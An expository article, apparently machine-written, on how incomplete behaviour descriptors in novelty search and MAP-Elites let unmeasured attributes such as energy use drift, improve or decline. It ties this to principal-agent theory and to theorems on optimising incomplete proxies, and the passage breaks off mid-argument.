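# Incomplete behaviour descriptors: what a search discovers when its measures leave out part of the true objective

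## How novelty search and quality-diversity search use a behaviour descriptor

A behaviour descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarises what a candidate solution does, such as where a robot ends up or how much of the time each of its feet touches the ground. Novelty search rewards solutions whose descriptors are unlike those it has already found. Quality-diversity search looks for a collection of solutions that have different descriptors and are each as good as possible at some task. Researchers have used these methods to evolve walking gaits, robot bodies, images and three-dimensional objects.

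The designer chooses the descriptor, which rarely covers everything they care about. For example, a robot's gait can be new and fast but still waste power or strain the joints. A descriptor is incomplete when it gives the same values to solutions that differ in something the designer cares about. The effect on the omitted properties depends on how the algorithms use the descriptor.

### Evolutionary search and deception

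Both methods come from evolutionary computation. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions, each encoded as a genome, which may be just a list of numbers. It runs each candidate, usually in a simulator, and a fitness function scores its performance. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The program copies a parent's genome with small random changes (mutation), sometimes mixes in parts of another parent's genome (crossover), scores the offspring, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The program only has to run candidates and record the results, so it doesn't need a formula linking genome to score. This makes the approach suitable for robots, because a usable formula can seldom be derived from their physics.

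Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that scoring candidates by their progress often steers a search away from its goal, a problem the field calls deception. In their example of a woven finger trap, pulling the fingers apart is the obvious way out but doesn't work, while pushing them together works but looks like a step backwards. Similarly, in a search for two-legged walking, early candidates all fall over, so a score for distance favours whichever one falls furthest, which is probably not a step towards walking. The useful intermediate steps, which Lehman and Stanley call stepping stones, may score nothing. The more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to know those steps in advance and design a score that rewards them.

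Lehman and Stanley first published their proposal to reward difference instead of progress in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). Under this scheme, a walker that falls in a new way scores as high as one that falls nearer the goal. Once the search has used up the easy ways to fall, only a candidate that stays upright for a while can be new, so the search may arrive at walking without rewarding it directly.

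Lehman and Stanley argue that a search for novelty need not wander forever, because the space of behaviours is much smaller than the space of genomes. Physics and the robot's own body limit what it can do, and the descriptor shrinks the space further. If the descriptor is the place where the robot stops, all the controllers that bring it to that place count as one behaviour. Their argument therefore rests partly on the descriptor leaving things out, since a descriptor that recorded everything would not provide this further reduction.

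### Novelty search step by step

The designer first chooses the descriptor and a way to measure the distance between two descriptors. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of its final position. For a two-legged walker, they recorded once a second for fifteen seconds how far the centre of mass had moved from its starting point.

The program then runs every candidate, works out its descriptor, and computes its novelty as the mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in descriptor space:

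$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new candidate, $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and $k$ is a fixed number the experimenter chooses by trial. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. If $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the candidate joins the archive. The most novel candidates become parents, and the cycle repeats. The program checks separately whether any candidate has met the goal, only to know when to stop.

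For example, suppose the descriptor is the distance a robot gets along a corridor, and that earlier robots stopped at 2, 3 and 5 metres. With $k = 2$, a new robot that stops at 4 metres has its nearest neighbours at 3 and 5 metres, and scores (1 + 1)/2 = 1. One that stops at 10 metres has its nearest neighbours at 5 and 3 metres, and scores (5 + 7)/2 = 6, so it is far more likely to have offspring. After a few of its descendants have also stopped near 10 metres, new robots that stop there score lower because their nearest neighbours are close. The archive keeps a record of earlier behaviours. Without it, the population could drift back to places it had abandoned and score highly there again.

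Implementations differ in how they measure distance. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that *Abandoning Objectives* uses squared Euclidean distance, which is not a metric in the mathematical sense. Squaring does not change which neighbours are nearest, but it gives large distances more weight in the average. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, use plain Euclidean distance, with $k = 20$.

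Novelty search solved a deceptive maze far more reliably than a search that rewarded progress. Over 50 runs, its two-legged walkers travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. Both searches based their rewards on the robot's position, but the novelty search descriptor also recorded its earlier positions.

*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls choosing the descriptor the most challenging aspect of novelty search. If the descriptor records only a maze robot's final position, two robots that reach the same spot by different routes are at distance zero from each other, so the later one gains nothing by its different route. Lehman and Stanley intended this, because they thought it was probably better to lump together behaviours that differ only in ways unrelated to the objective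 than to spend effort exploring them. That advice is sound when the objective is complete, but it doesn't protect a designer who also cares about something the objective omits, such as how often the robot scrapes the walls.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search does not reward improvements to a solution it has already found. A second walker with the same descriptor and a much better gait does not count as new. Selecting for fitness across the whole population would reward the better gait, but it removes much of the variety because very different kinds of solution compete directly. Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition gives a candidate one reward for novelty and another for outperforming its nearest neighbours in descriptor space. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents a simpler algorithm, MAP-Elites, which divides descriptor space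 into a grid of cells and keeps the fittest solution found in each.

The designer supplies a fitness function, a descriptor, and a decision about how finely to divide each descriptor dimension. The program starts with a batch of random genomes, evaluates them, and puts each into the cell that matches its descriptor. If several land in the same cell, only the fittest stays. From then on it repeats one short loop:

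1. Select a filled cell at random and take the solution stored there.
2. Mutate a copy of it.
3. Evaluate the copy, which yields a descriptor and a fitness.
4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
5. Store the copy if the cell is empty or if the copy is fitter than the occupant, which the program then discards. Otherwise discard the copy.

Designs compete only with others in the same cell. In Mouret and Clune's example, the descriptor of a robot design is its height, weight and energy use per metre, so the fastest tall, heavy robot does not compete with the fastest short, light one. Some cells stay empty, either because no possible design has that combination of values or because the search failed to find one. Mouret and Clune note that many genomes, perhaps infinitely many, can map to the same cell, since many different blueprints give robots of equal height, weight and energy use.

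A decade later, *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the same basic algorithm and notes that most variants differ only in how they produce the new candidate. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) describes variants that replace the grid with an unstructured archive. These use the mean distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours instead, and are useful when the bounds of descriptor space are not known beforehand. In all these variants, the algorithm still receives a descriptor and a fitness for each solution.

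### Descriptor, fitness and true objective

In one experiment with a six-legged walking robot, the descriptor, the fitness and the designer's actual goal were all different. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to build a large repertoire of gaits so that the robot could quickly find another way to walk after losing a leg. The genome is a list of 36 numbers that set the size and timing of the joint movements. Each number can take 21 values, which makes roughly $4 \times 10^{47}$ possible controllers.

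The descriptor is six numbers, each the share of time that one leg touches the ground. The simulator checks every 30 milliseconds which feet are down and averages the results. Each share can take five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. The fitness is how far the robot moves in a set direction in five seconds.

The true objective is everything the designer cares about in a gait, whether or not anyone measures it. Cully and colleagues gave their robot one mission, to go forward as fast as possible. Someone who had to own and maintain the robot would also want it to use little energy, put its feet down gently and wear out slowly. Wear concerned the team too. They compared variants of their method in simulation because doing so on the physical robot would have taken months and repeatedly worn it out or broken it. Yet neither the default descriptor nor the fitness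 includes energy, impact force or wear, so these are omitted attributes for an owner who cares about them.

The simulator could have supplied at least some of this information. In a supplementary experiment, the team built other maps that used energy use per leg or average ground force per leg as the descriptor instead of foot contact. After 17 trials on a damaged simulated robot, the median speed with every hand-picked alternative was within 17 per cent of the default. This is good evidence that recovery does not depend on a lucky choice of descriptor. But the experiment compared walking speeds, so it does not show how much energy the gaits in the default map used.

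The same quantity can serve as the descriptor, the fitness or the true objective, so the three are easily confused. Mouret and Clune put energy use in the descriptor and speed in the fitness, but another designer might make low energy use the fitness. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose coordinates are the descriptor and whose average speed in reaching its targets is the fitness. The roles differ in how they affect the search loop. In MAP-Elites, the descriptor determines which solutions compete with one another, and the fitness determines which of them wins. The true objective affects the loop only through the part of it that the designer has written into the descriptor or the fitness.

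A descriptor can be aligned with the true objective and still be incomplete. Pugh, Soros and Stanley call a descriptor aligned to the degree that finding new values tends also to lead to higher fitness, and the idea extends naturally from fitness to the true objective. Final position in a maze is strongly aligned, because a robot that keeps stopping in new places will eventually stop at the exit. But final position does not record collisions, energy use or anything else that happened on the way. Good alignment is therefore no evidence that a descriptor is complete, and it may make the omissions easier to overlook, since the search visibly succeeds.

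### Coverage and QD-score

Two figures usually summarise a quality-diversity run. Coverage is the fraction of cells that contain a solution. Mouret and Clune count only the cells that some genome could fill, and since nobody knows that number for a hard problem, they substitute the number of cells that at least one run of any algorithm has filled. QD-score adds up the fitness of the best solution in every cell:

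$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

where $t$ is the number of cells and $Q_i$ is the highest fitness found in cell $i$, or zero if the cell is empty. A run can raise its score by filling new cells or by improving the solutions in old ones. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) still describes it as the common way to evaluate a set of solutions.

In Cully and colleagues' experiment with the six-legged robot, MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 of the 15,625 cells (83 per cent) after 20 million evaluations, with an average speed of 0.22 metres per second. Random sampling with the same budget filled about 8,600 cells (55 per cent), with an average speed of 0.06 metres per second. With speed as the fitness, multiplying the number of filled cells by the average speed gives QD-scores of roughly 2,850 for MAP-Elites and 520 for random sampling.

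Coverage depends only on descriptors, and QD-score depends only on descriptors and fitness, so neither reflects an omitted attribute. Both would stay the same if every gait in the map used ten times the energy. A QD-score can even rise while performance on the true objective gets worse. Suppose the fitness is now distance, and a cell holds a gait that covers 1.50 metres using 200 units of energy. If a mutation produces a gait in the same cell that covers 1.52 metres using 400 units, MAP-Elites replaces the first gait with the second. Coverage stays the same and the QD-score rises by 0.02, but that entry's energy use doubles.

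Other measures share the limitation because they too are functions of descriptor and fitness. Mouret and Clune also report how close a run comes to the best known fitness in each cell, averaged either over all the cells that any run has filled or over only those that this run filled. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) uses no cells and lets each solution contribute to the region around its descriptor in proportion to its quality. An evaluator can, however, score a search with measures other than the ones that drove it. Pugh, Soros and Stanley scored their maze robots by the shortest drivable path to the goal, a quantity they withheld from the algorithms. Such a score can include more than the search's own measures, but only quantities that somebody has thought to add.

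The designer chooses a few numbers, and any other property of a solution affects its survival only through those numbers. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) notes that a quality-diversity archive lets people choose among finished solutions without first encoding every preference as an objective. With 13,000 gaits, a designer can measure the energy use of each and pick one that uses little energy and is fast enough. This is a real advantage over a search that returns a single solution. But each cell covers about $10^{43}$ possible controllers on average, and the standard archive keeps only the gait that walked furthest, so the designer cannot choose a different gait from the same cell.

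Cully and colleagues ran into that limit with a second robot, an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The descriptor was the gripper's final position, and the fitness favoured postures in which all the joints bend by similar amounts, so the map held a single posture for each spot the arm could reach. The team tested the arm under 14 kinds of damage. Under twelve of them, it got within five centimetres of the bin's centre in every run. Under the other two, it did so in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs, because the map lacked the postures that would have worked despite the damage. The team attributed this mainly to the descriptor, which they had chosen for its simplicity and which missed some of the important ways the arm's behaviour could vary.

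## What selection does to a quantity that nobody measures

Alignment and completeness are different properties. The arm's descriptor was incomplete, but it was well aligned with the task because each new gripper position was another place to drop a ball.

### Alignment and completeness

Completeness has an exact definition. Write $b(x)$ for the descriptor of a solution $x$, and $u(x)$ for the list of everything the designer cares about in it. The descriptor is complete if, for every pair of solutions $x$ and $y$,

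$$b(x) = b(y) \implies u(x) = u(y)$$

Unlike this condition, which is independent of the search, alignment depends on which new descriptor values mutation can reach and on what tends to come with them.

Robots in mazes provide an example of every combination. Suppose the designer cares only whether the robot reaches the exit. The robot's final position shows whether it did, so final position is a complete descriptor. In a maze with a closed outer wall it is also aligned, and Lehman and Stanley's novelty search solved their hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. They then removed two of the walls, so that a robot could leave the maze and roam the empty space around it. Final position was still complete, but it was now poorly aligned, because a robot could keep reaching new places outside without learning to get round a wall. As a result, novelty search solved the opened maze in only 5 of 100 runs.

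In the closed maze, final position is aligned but incomplete for a designer who also minds how often the robot scrapes the walls.

A descriptor can also fail in both ways. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley split each trial into five equal parts and recorded which of the four compass directions the robot faced most often in each. That gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible values, and a search can find all of them without any robot reaching the exit. Two robots with the same five directions can finish in different places, one at the exit and the other in a dead end. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, give a simpler case in which the descriptor is the direction the robot faces at the end, so a robot that spins on the spot can produce every value.

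Pugh, Soros and Stanley suggest that a designer can anticipate alignment when each descriptor value goes with a narrow range of fitness and neighbouring values have similar best fitness. The first sign resembles completeness, but only with respect to fitness. For example, the robot's final position determines its distance from the exit exactly but does not determine the number of scrapes. The two signs do not guarantee alignment, since final position also has both in the opened maze.

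### Solutions that share a descriptor value

To see what happens to an omitted attribute, it helps to look at all the solutions that have one descriptor value $v$:

$$F_v = \{x : b(x) = v\}$$

Mathematicians call such a set a fibre. In MAP-Elites, $v$ stands for a cell, and the set contains every solution that falls in that cell. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes the whole task as a separate optimisation for each descriptor value. For every $v$, the search should find

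$$x^*_v = \underset{x \in F_v}{\arg\max}\; f(x)$$

where $f$ is the fitness. An omitted attribute appears nowhere in this formula. If two members of $F_v$ have the same fitness, either one is a correct answer, even if it uses ten times as much energy as the other.

In practice, when two gaits in the same cell are equally fit, the search keeps the one it found first, even if the other puts less stress on the joints. This is because a new solution must be fitter than the current one to replace it.

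Designers usually rely on the fitness to pick a good solution from each set, which can work for any attribute the fitness includes. Selection can still change an attribute the fitness leaves out, but only through that attribute's connection with the descriptor and the fitness.

### Drift, improvement and decline

An omitted attribute drifts when it does not affect what the search selects. Its value tends towards whatever mutation most easily produces. For example, if most random changes to a gait make it waste more energy, and the waste does not slow the robot down, the gaits will become more wasteful over time even though selection does not favour waste.

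Neural network size was an attribute of this kind in Lehman and Stanley's experiments. They used NEAT, which starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections by mutation. Their novelty search and their search for progress used the same mutation settings, and neither rewarded small networks. On the easier of their two closed mazes, solutions averaged 24.6 connections under novelty search and 66.7 under the search for progress. For the two-legged walkers, the averages were 87.5 and 272.9.

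Drift could account for some of this gap. The search for progress needed about 56,000 evaluations to solve the easier maze, compared with 18,000 for novelty search, so mutation had more time to add connections. Lehman and Stanley take the smaller networks as a sign that novelty search reaches complex behaviour more efficiently, and the numbers are compatible with that too. Either way, a designer who needed a network small enough for a cheap chip would have done much better with novelty search, even though neither search rewarded small networks.

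An omitted attribute improves when it correlates with something the search selects for. Doncieux and colleagues found this for evolvability, which they define as how widely and evenly a solution's mutated offspring can cover the space of possible outcomes. They compared novelty search with several alternatives on a mathematical toy problem, a maze, and a simulated arm that pushes a ball. To measure evolvability, they generated 1,000 or 5,000 extra offspring for each individual, recorded their outcomes, and then discarded them, so the search received no information about evolvability.

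Over 1,000 generations, novelty search produced individuals whose offspring spread more widely and evenly than the offspring of individuals produced by fitness-based search or random selection. According to Doncieux and colleagues, once the search has visited every reachable outcome, a robot can score as novel only by landing in an area that recent robots have rarely reached, which is usually far from where its parent landed. Selection therefore favours genomes whose offspring land far from their parents.

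They tested this by restarting the population with random individuals and freezing the set of past behaviours used to compute novelty. Evolvability stayed low, but it soon recovered in a control run where the set kept changing. This is good evidence that the improvement comes from the selection pressure rather than a quirk of the tasks.

However, earlier experiments on two-legged walking and on mazes with narrow corridors found that novelty search gave lower evolvability than a search for fitness. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that solutions to these tasks are too fragile. If nearly every mutated walker falls over, few offspring make a successful jump, and their parent loses its place before it can produce enough that do. The same algorithm can therefore improve an omitted attribute on one task and worsen it on another.

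An omitted attribute declines when solutions can gain fitness by having less of it. Mouret and Clune describe a case in evolved soft robots, whose bodies consist of small cubes of muscle, soft tissue and a stiff material like bone. Cheney and colleagues had earlier found that their evolved robots rarely used bone, and that changing the settings and the environment made little difference. Mouret and Clune then made a map that kept the robot that travelled furthest for each combination of bone content and body size. For almost every body size, robots with more bone were slower, which suggests why bone had been so scarce. If a designer had wanted a stiff body, perhaps to carry a load, selection for speed would have removed the stiffness.

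The same map contained a strip of unusually fast robots that were only one cube thick. Mouret and Clune attributed the robots' speed to a quirk of the simulator. Neither the descriptor nor the fitness measured whether a body would work outside the simulator, so robots that gained speed from the quirk could win their cells.

How selection changes an unmeasured attribute depends on how that attribute varies with fitness among solutions that compete with each other, which in MAP-Elites means those in the same cell. A trend across the whole population can mislead. Large robots may use more energy than small ones and also travel further, but if the two sizes never share a cell, that trend alone doesn't determine which large robot wins.

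### An invented example with eight controllers

The numbers in this example are invented. A designer tests eight controllers for a walking robot, each for the same fixed time. The descriptor is the distance covered, divided into cells one metre wide. The designer also cares about energy use and about the peak impact of the feet on the ground, measured in multiples of the robot's body weight.

| Controller | Cell | Distance (m) | Energy (J) | Peak impact (body weights) |
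|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0–1 m | 0.8 | 20 | 1.5 |
| B | 0–1 m | 0.9 | 60 | 4 |
| C | 1–2 m | 1.6 | 45 | 2 |
| D | 1–2 m | 1.7 | 40 | 3.5 |
| E | 1–2 m | 1.9 | 130 | 6 |
| F | 2–3 m | 2.4 | 90 | 2.5 |
| G | 2–3 m | 2.5 | 70 | 5 |
| H | 2–3 m | 2.9 | 260 | 9 |

Suppose the fitness is also distance. After evaluating all eight controllers, MAP-Elites keeps B, E and H, which went furthest in their cells. If the fitness is low energy use instead, it keeps A, D and G. The next table compares these two archives with the gentlest controller from each cell, and with the average result of picking one controller from each cell at random.

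| Choice within each cell | Controllers | Mean distance (m) | Mean energy (J) | Mean peak impact (body weights) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longest distance | B, E, H | 1.90 | 150 | 6.3 |
| Lowest energy | A, D, G | 1.67 | 43 | 3.3 |
| Lowest impact | A, C, F | 1.60 | 52 | 2.0 |
| Random | Any one per cell | 1.73 | 84 | 4.0 |

The random row shows the energy and impact to expect when the fitness is unrelated to either. Selecting for distance makes both much worse. Compared with the gentlest controllers, the selected ones travel 19 per cent farther but use nearly three times the energy and have more than three times the impact. Coverage is the same for every choice, since all three cells are full. With distance as the fitness, the QD-score is 5.7 for B, E and H and 4.8 for A, C and F, so the archive that is hardest on the robot ranks highest by the standard measures.

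Selecting for low energy also reduces impact, from 4.0 to 3.3, even though impact isn't measured, because it discards E and H, the controllers that use the most energy and have the hardest footfalls. Among the remaining controllers, however, lower energy use comes with higher impact. D uses 5 joules less than C but hits the ground 75 per cent harder, and G uses 20 joules less than F but has twice the impact. The archive ends up with two-thirds more impact than necessary.

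Energy use can fall early in a run and rise later, which the final averages don't show. Suppose distance is the fitness and the search finds C, then D, then E. When D replaces C, energy use falls from 45 to 40 joules, so a designer checking the archive at that point would see distance and energy improving together. When E replaces D, energy use rises to 130 joules. In the last cell, it likewise goes from 90 to 70 and then to 260. Early progress may come from removing clumsiness, which also saves energy, and late progress from using more energy. A favourable trend early in a run is therefore weak evidence of how the run will end, and there are theorems on when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually do harm.

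The designer can still choose among the finished solutions, which is the benefit that *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* points to. But in the archive that selected for distance, every controller that reaches at least 1.5 metres uses 130 joules or more. The search had found a 40-joule controller that also reached that distance, but discarded it.

### The same attribute under novelty search

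Novelty search has no fitness, so solutions that share a descriptor value never compete with each other on quality. In the same example of eight controllers, suppose the descriptor is the exact distance and novelty is the mean difference from the two nearest neighbours. Controller A, at 0.8 metres, has its nearest neighbours at 0.9 and 1.6 metres and scores (0.1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.45. Controller H, at 2.9 metres, has its nearest neighbours at 2.5 and 2.4 metres and scores (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45. They tie for the highest novelty, although one uses the least energy of the eight and the other uses the most.

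This indifference persists in the long run. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx argue in *Novelty search* (2019) that the method eventually behaves like a uniform random search, and later work describes it as tending to sample the space of behaviours evenly. Sampling behaviours evenly does not constrain which solution represents each one. If wasteful controllers are the easiest way to cover 1.9 metres, most of the controllers found at that distance will be wasteful.

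Novelty search can still push an omitted attribute such as energy use in one direction, because some descriptor values take more energy to reach than others. In the invented example, the lowest-energy controllers in the three cells use 20, 40 and 70 joules. No robot can cover less than zero metres, so A's descendants soon run out of new distances at the short end, while H's can find new ones beyond 2.9 metres. As the search moves outwards, average energy use will rise. The same happens in MAP-Elites when it fills distant cells. With distance as the fitness, MAP-Elites also raises energy use within each cell, as when it selects a 130-joule controller over a 40-joule one.

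The two methods also differ in how long they keep what they find. In MAP-Elites, a frugal gait that happens to be the fittest in its cell can stay and produce offspring for the whole run. In the version of novelty search that Doncieux and colleagues ran, parents came only from the current population, and individuals were replaced soon after their part of the space became crowded. Novelty search is therefore less likely to drive out frugal gaits systematically, but also less likely to keep a good one.

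### Solutions that leave no offspring

Losing a frugal controller makes one entry in the archive worse and also affects the rest of the search, because after the first random batch MAP-Elites makes every new candidate from a solution it has kept. In a map with 13,000 filled cells, like the one for the six-legged robot, the algorithm picks any given gait as a parent about once in 13,000 evaluations. A frugal gait that is replaced after 1,000 evaluations has a 93 per cent chance of never having been a parent.

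This matters because solutions with the same behaviour can have very different offspring. The toy problem that Doncieux and colleagues used makes the point exactly. A genome is two numbers between −5 and 5, and its behaviour is

$$b(x_1, x_2) = -5 \sin\left(\frac{2\pi x_1}{11 - 1.8\,x_2}\right)$$

The genomes (0, 5) and (0, −5) both have behaviour 0. A mutation that adds 0.1 to the first number changes the behaviour of (0, 5) by about 1.5 and that of (0, −5) by about 0.16. If the two genomes were equally fit, MAP-Elites would keep whichever it found first, and the behaviours it could easily reach next would depend on which one that happened to be.

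The effects can spread well beyond one cell. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of solutions in a map of small neural networks. Most parents came from nearby, and none in their sample came from more than halfway across the map, but over many generations lineages passed through widely separated regions. The four final solutions they traced back to the beginning all descended from the same random starting network. If a slightly fitter network had displaced one of their early ancestors, parts of the map far from that cell might have turned out differently.

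Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, give another reason to expect a common bias across cells. They argue that the best solutions tend to be genetically similar, so even a varied archive probably occupies only a small part of the space of genomes. If the fitness ignores energy, that part will contain genomes that travel far regardless of how much energy they use, and mutating them will mostly produce similar genomes. Frugal designs would then become rare even in cells where they would have won had the fitness included energy.

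How much this harms the search depends on which solutions the descriptor groups together. Lehman and Stanley tested this by laying grids over their hard maze and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from two squares by two up to grids with squares so small that the grouping made little difference, with 40 runs on each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. With the worst grid, four by four, the search took about three times as long as it did with exact positions.

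They then used the robot's distance from the exit as the only descriptor, and novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Robots in the same grid square stopped near one another, and any of them may serve as a starting point for the next step. But robots at the same distance from the exit can be on opposite sides of a wall, one close to a route out and the other stuck. Once the search has recorded the stuck one, it gives little reward for finding the other. Lehman and Stanley conclude that lumping behaviours together does harm when it interferes with finding stepping stones.

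An omitted attribute can hide stepping stones in the same way. To extend the invented example, suppose that small improvements to G's economical stride would lead to a controller that covers four metres, whereas H is already at the limit of its motors. When H displaces G, the search loses its route to four metres, and the cell for that distance may stay empty. The designer left energy out of the measures, but the resulting gap is in distance, which both the descriptor and the fitness included. It looks the same as a gap that no controller could fill.

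In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley describe a variant of MAP-Elites meant to save some of these lost lines of descent. Each cell has a second place, and a newcomer less fit than the occupant has a 30 per cent chance of taking it. In the example, this would give G's relatives a chance to reproduce after H arrives. But any less fit newcomer can take the second place, so a wasteful controller could take it from a frugal one just as easily.

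## Predicting how much an omission will cost

Economists encountered this problem before computer scientists did. An employer who pays for measured results has to worry about the parts of the job that nobody measures, just as a robot designer has to worry about energy use when the fitness function measures only distance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing contracts with designing AI systems, since both require people to translate what they want into terms that somebody can implement. The economists' models, and theorems that build on them, help predict how much harm an omission will do.

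### Measured and unmeasured tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher paid according to students' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics of such schemes predict that teachers will neglect whatever the tests leave out.

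Suppose the worker puts effort $t_1$ into the measured task and $t_2$ into the unmeasured one, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$. The employer pays a bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured result. If the measurement is exact and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The important term is $C_{12}$, which is how much harder one task gets as the worker does more of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same time or energy, and negative when doing one makes the other easier.

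For example, let $B_1 = B_2 = 1$ and $C_{22} = 2$. If the tasks compete, with $C_{12} = 1$, the best bonus is 0.5. If they complement each other, with $C_{12} = -1$, it is 1.5, because paying for the measured task also encourages work on the unmeasured one. If the tasks compete and the unmeasured one is three times as valuable ($B_2 = 3$), the best bonus is −0.5, so the employer should penalise success at the measured task even though it is valuable and easy to measure.

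Robots have both kinds of pair: removing a stumble makes a gait both faster and gentler, whereas later gains in speed may cost gentleness.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the employer should pay no bonus. A homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to take care over details, which isn't. If the job is worthless without the care, and the contractor finds effort on both tasks equally tiring, any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from the details, so a fixed wage is best. This advice doesn't transfer to search algorithms, because it assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks, whereas a search with no selection for fitness drifts.

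### Distortion as an angle

The economist George Baker describes the mismatch between a measure and the true value as an angle. Write the worker's efforts as a vector $a = (a_1, a_2)$. The true value of the work is $f \cdot a$ and the measured result is $g \cdot a$, so $f$ lists what each kind of effort is worth and $g$ lists what it adds to the measure. If effort costs the worker $(a_1^2 + a_2^2)/2$ and the bonus is $b$ per measured unit, the worker chooses $a = b\,g$. The value of the work minus the cost of the effort is then

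$$b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,b^2\,|g|^2$$

The best bonus is $b = (f \cdot g)/|g|^2$. It gives the employer and worker together a fraction $\cos^2\theta$ of what they could get with a perfect measure, where $\theta$ is the angle between $f$ and $g$.

In the following invented cases, the first kind of effort goes into speed and the second into soft footfalls.

| Worth of each effort, $f$ | Effect on the measure, $g$ | Angle | Share of the best possible value |
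|---|---|---:|---:|
| (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 18° | 90% |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 45° | 50% |
| (1, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 72° | 10% |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 90° | 0% |

In the first two rows, the measure simply leaves out soft footfalls, and the loss depends on how much they matter compared with speed. In the last two rows, soft footfalls also lower the measured result, and the loss is much larger. If $g$ were (1, −2), the angle would exceed 90° and any positive bonus would do harm.

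Strong incentives can also do harm when the angle is wide. In the third row, the best bonus is 0.4, and a bonus of 0.8 cancels the gain. A bonus of 1 gives −0.125, which is worse than no bonus.

This calculation keeps the angle fixed, but in practice the angle can change during optimisation, as it does once a robot has stopped stumbling.

### When an incomplete proxy must do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when an optimiser pushes an incomplete proxy as far as it will go. A proxy is the score that an optimiser maximises in place of the true objective. Their model has four parts:

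- A state is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the designer wants more of each. Energy use would therefore enter as energy saved.
- The attributes share a budget. A state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ also has a floor $b_i$ below which it can't fall.
- The designer's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
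- The proxy rises with each of the $J < L$ attributes it mentions and ignores the others. The optimiser moves through feasible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been the best one. They point out that this outcome need not be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable.

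Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low. The set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be closed and bounded for every $u$. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then, for any $u$, optimising the proxy ends with utility at or below $u$ if the lower limit on some omitted attribute is low enough. The closed and bounded condition is also necessary, because where it fails, an optimiser can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

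The proof that ruin follows is short. Among the feasible states with utility of at least $u$, one has the highest proxy score, because the set of such states is closed and bounded. From that state, the optimiser can still lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one it includes, provided the omitted attribute is above its floor. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so an optimiser that reaches the highest possible score must end with utility below $u$.

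A hypothetical robot with two attributes shows how much the floor matters. Its speed $x$ and gentleness $y$ are measured relative to a balanced design, with the budget $x + y \le 0$ and utility $U = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}$. The proxy is speed alone. The robot starts slow and gentle, and it loses one unit of gentleness for each unit of speed it gains.

| Speed $x$ | Gentleness $y$ | Utility |
|---:|---:|---:|
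| −2 | 2 | −7.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 4 | −4 | −54.6 |

If gentleness can't fall below −1, optimising speed raises utility from −7.5 to −3.1, so the designer is better off despite the omission. With a floor of −2, optimising speed gains nothing, and with a floor of −4, it leaves the designer much worse off. The three cases look identical until the robot reaches the balanced design.

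The shape of the utility matters as well. If it were simply $x + y$, each swap of gentleness for speed would leave it unchanged, and the theorem wouldn't apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

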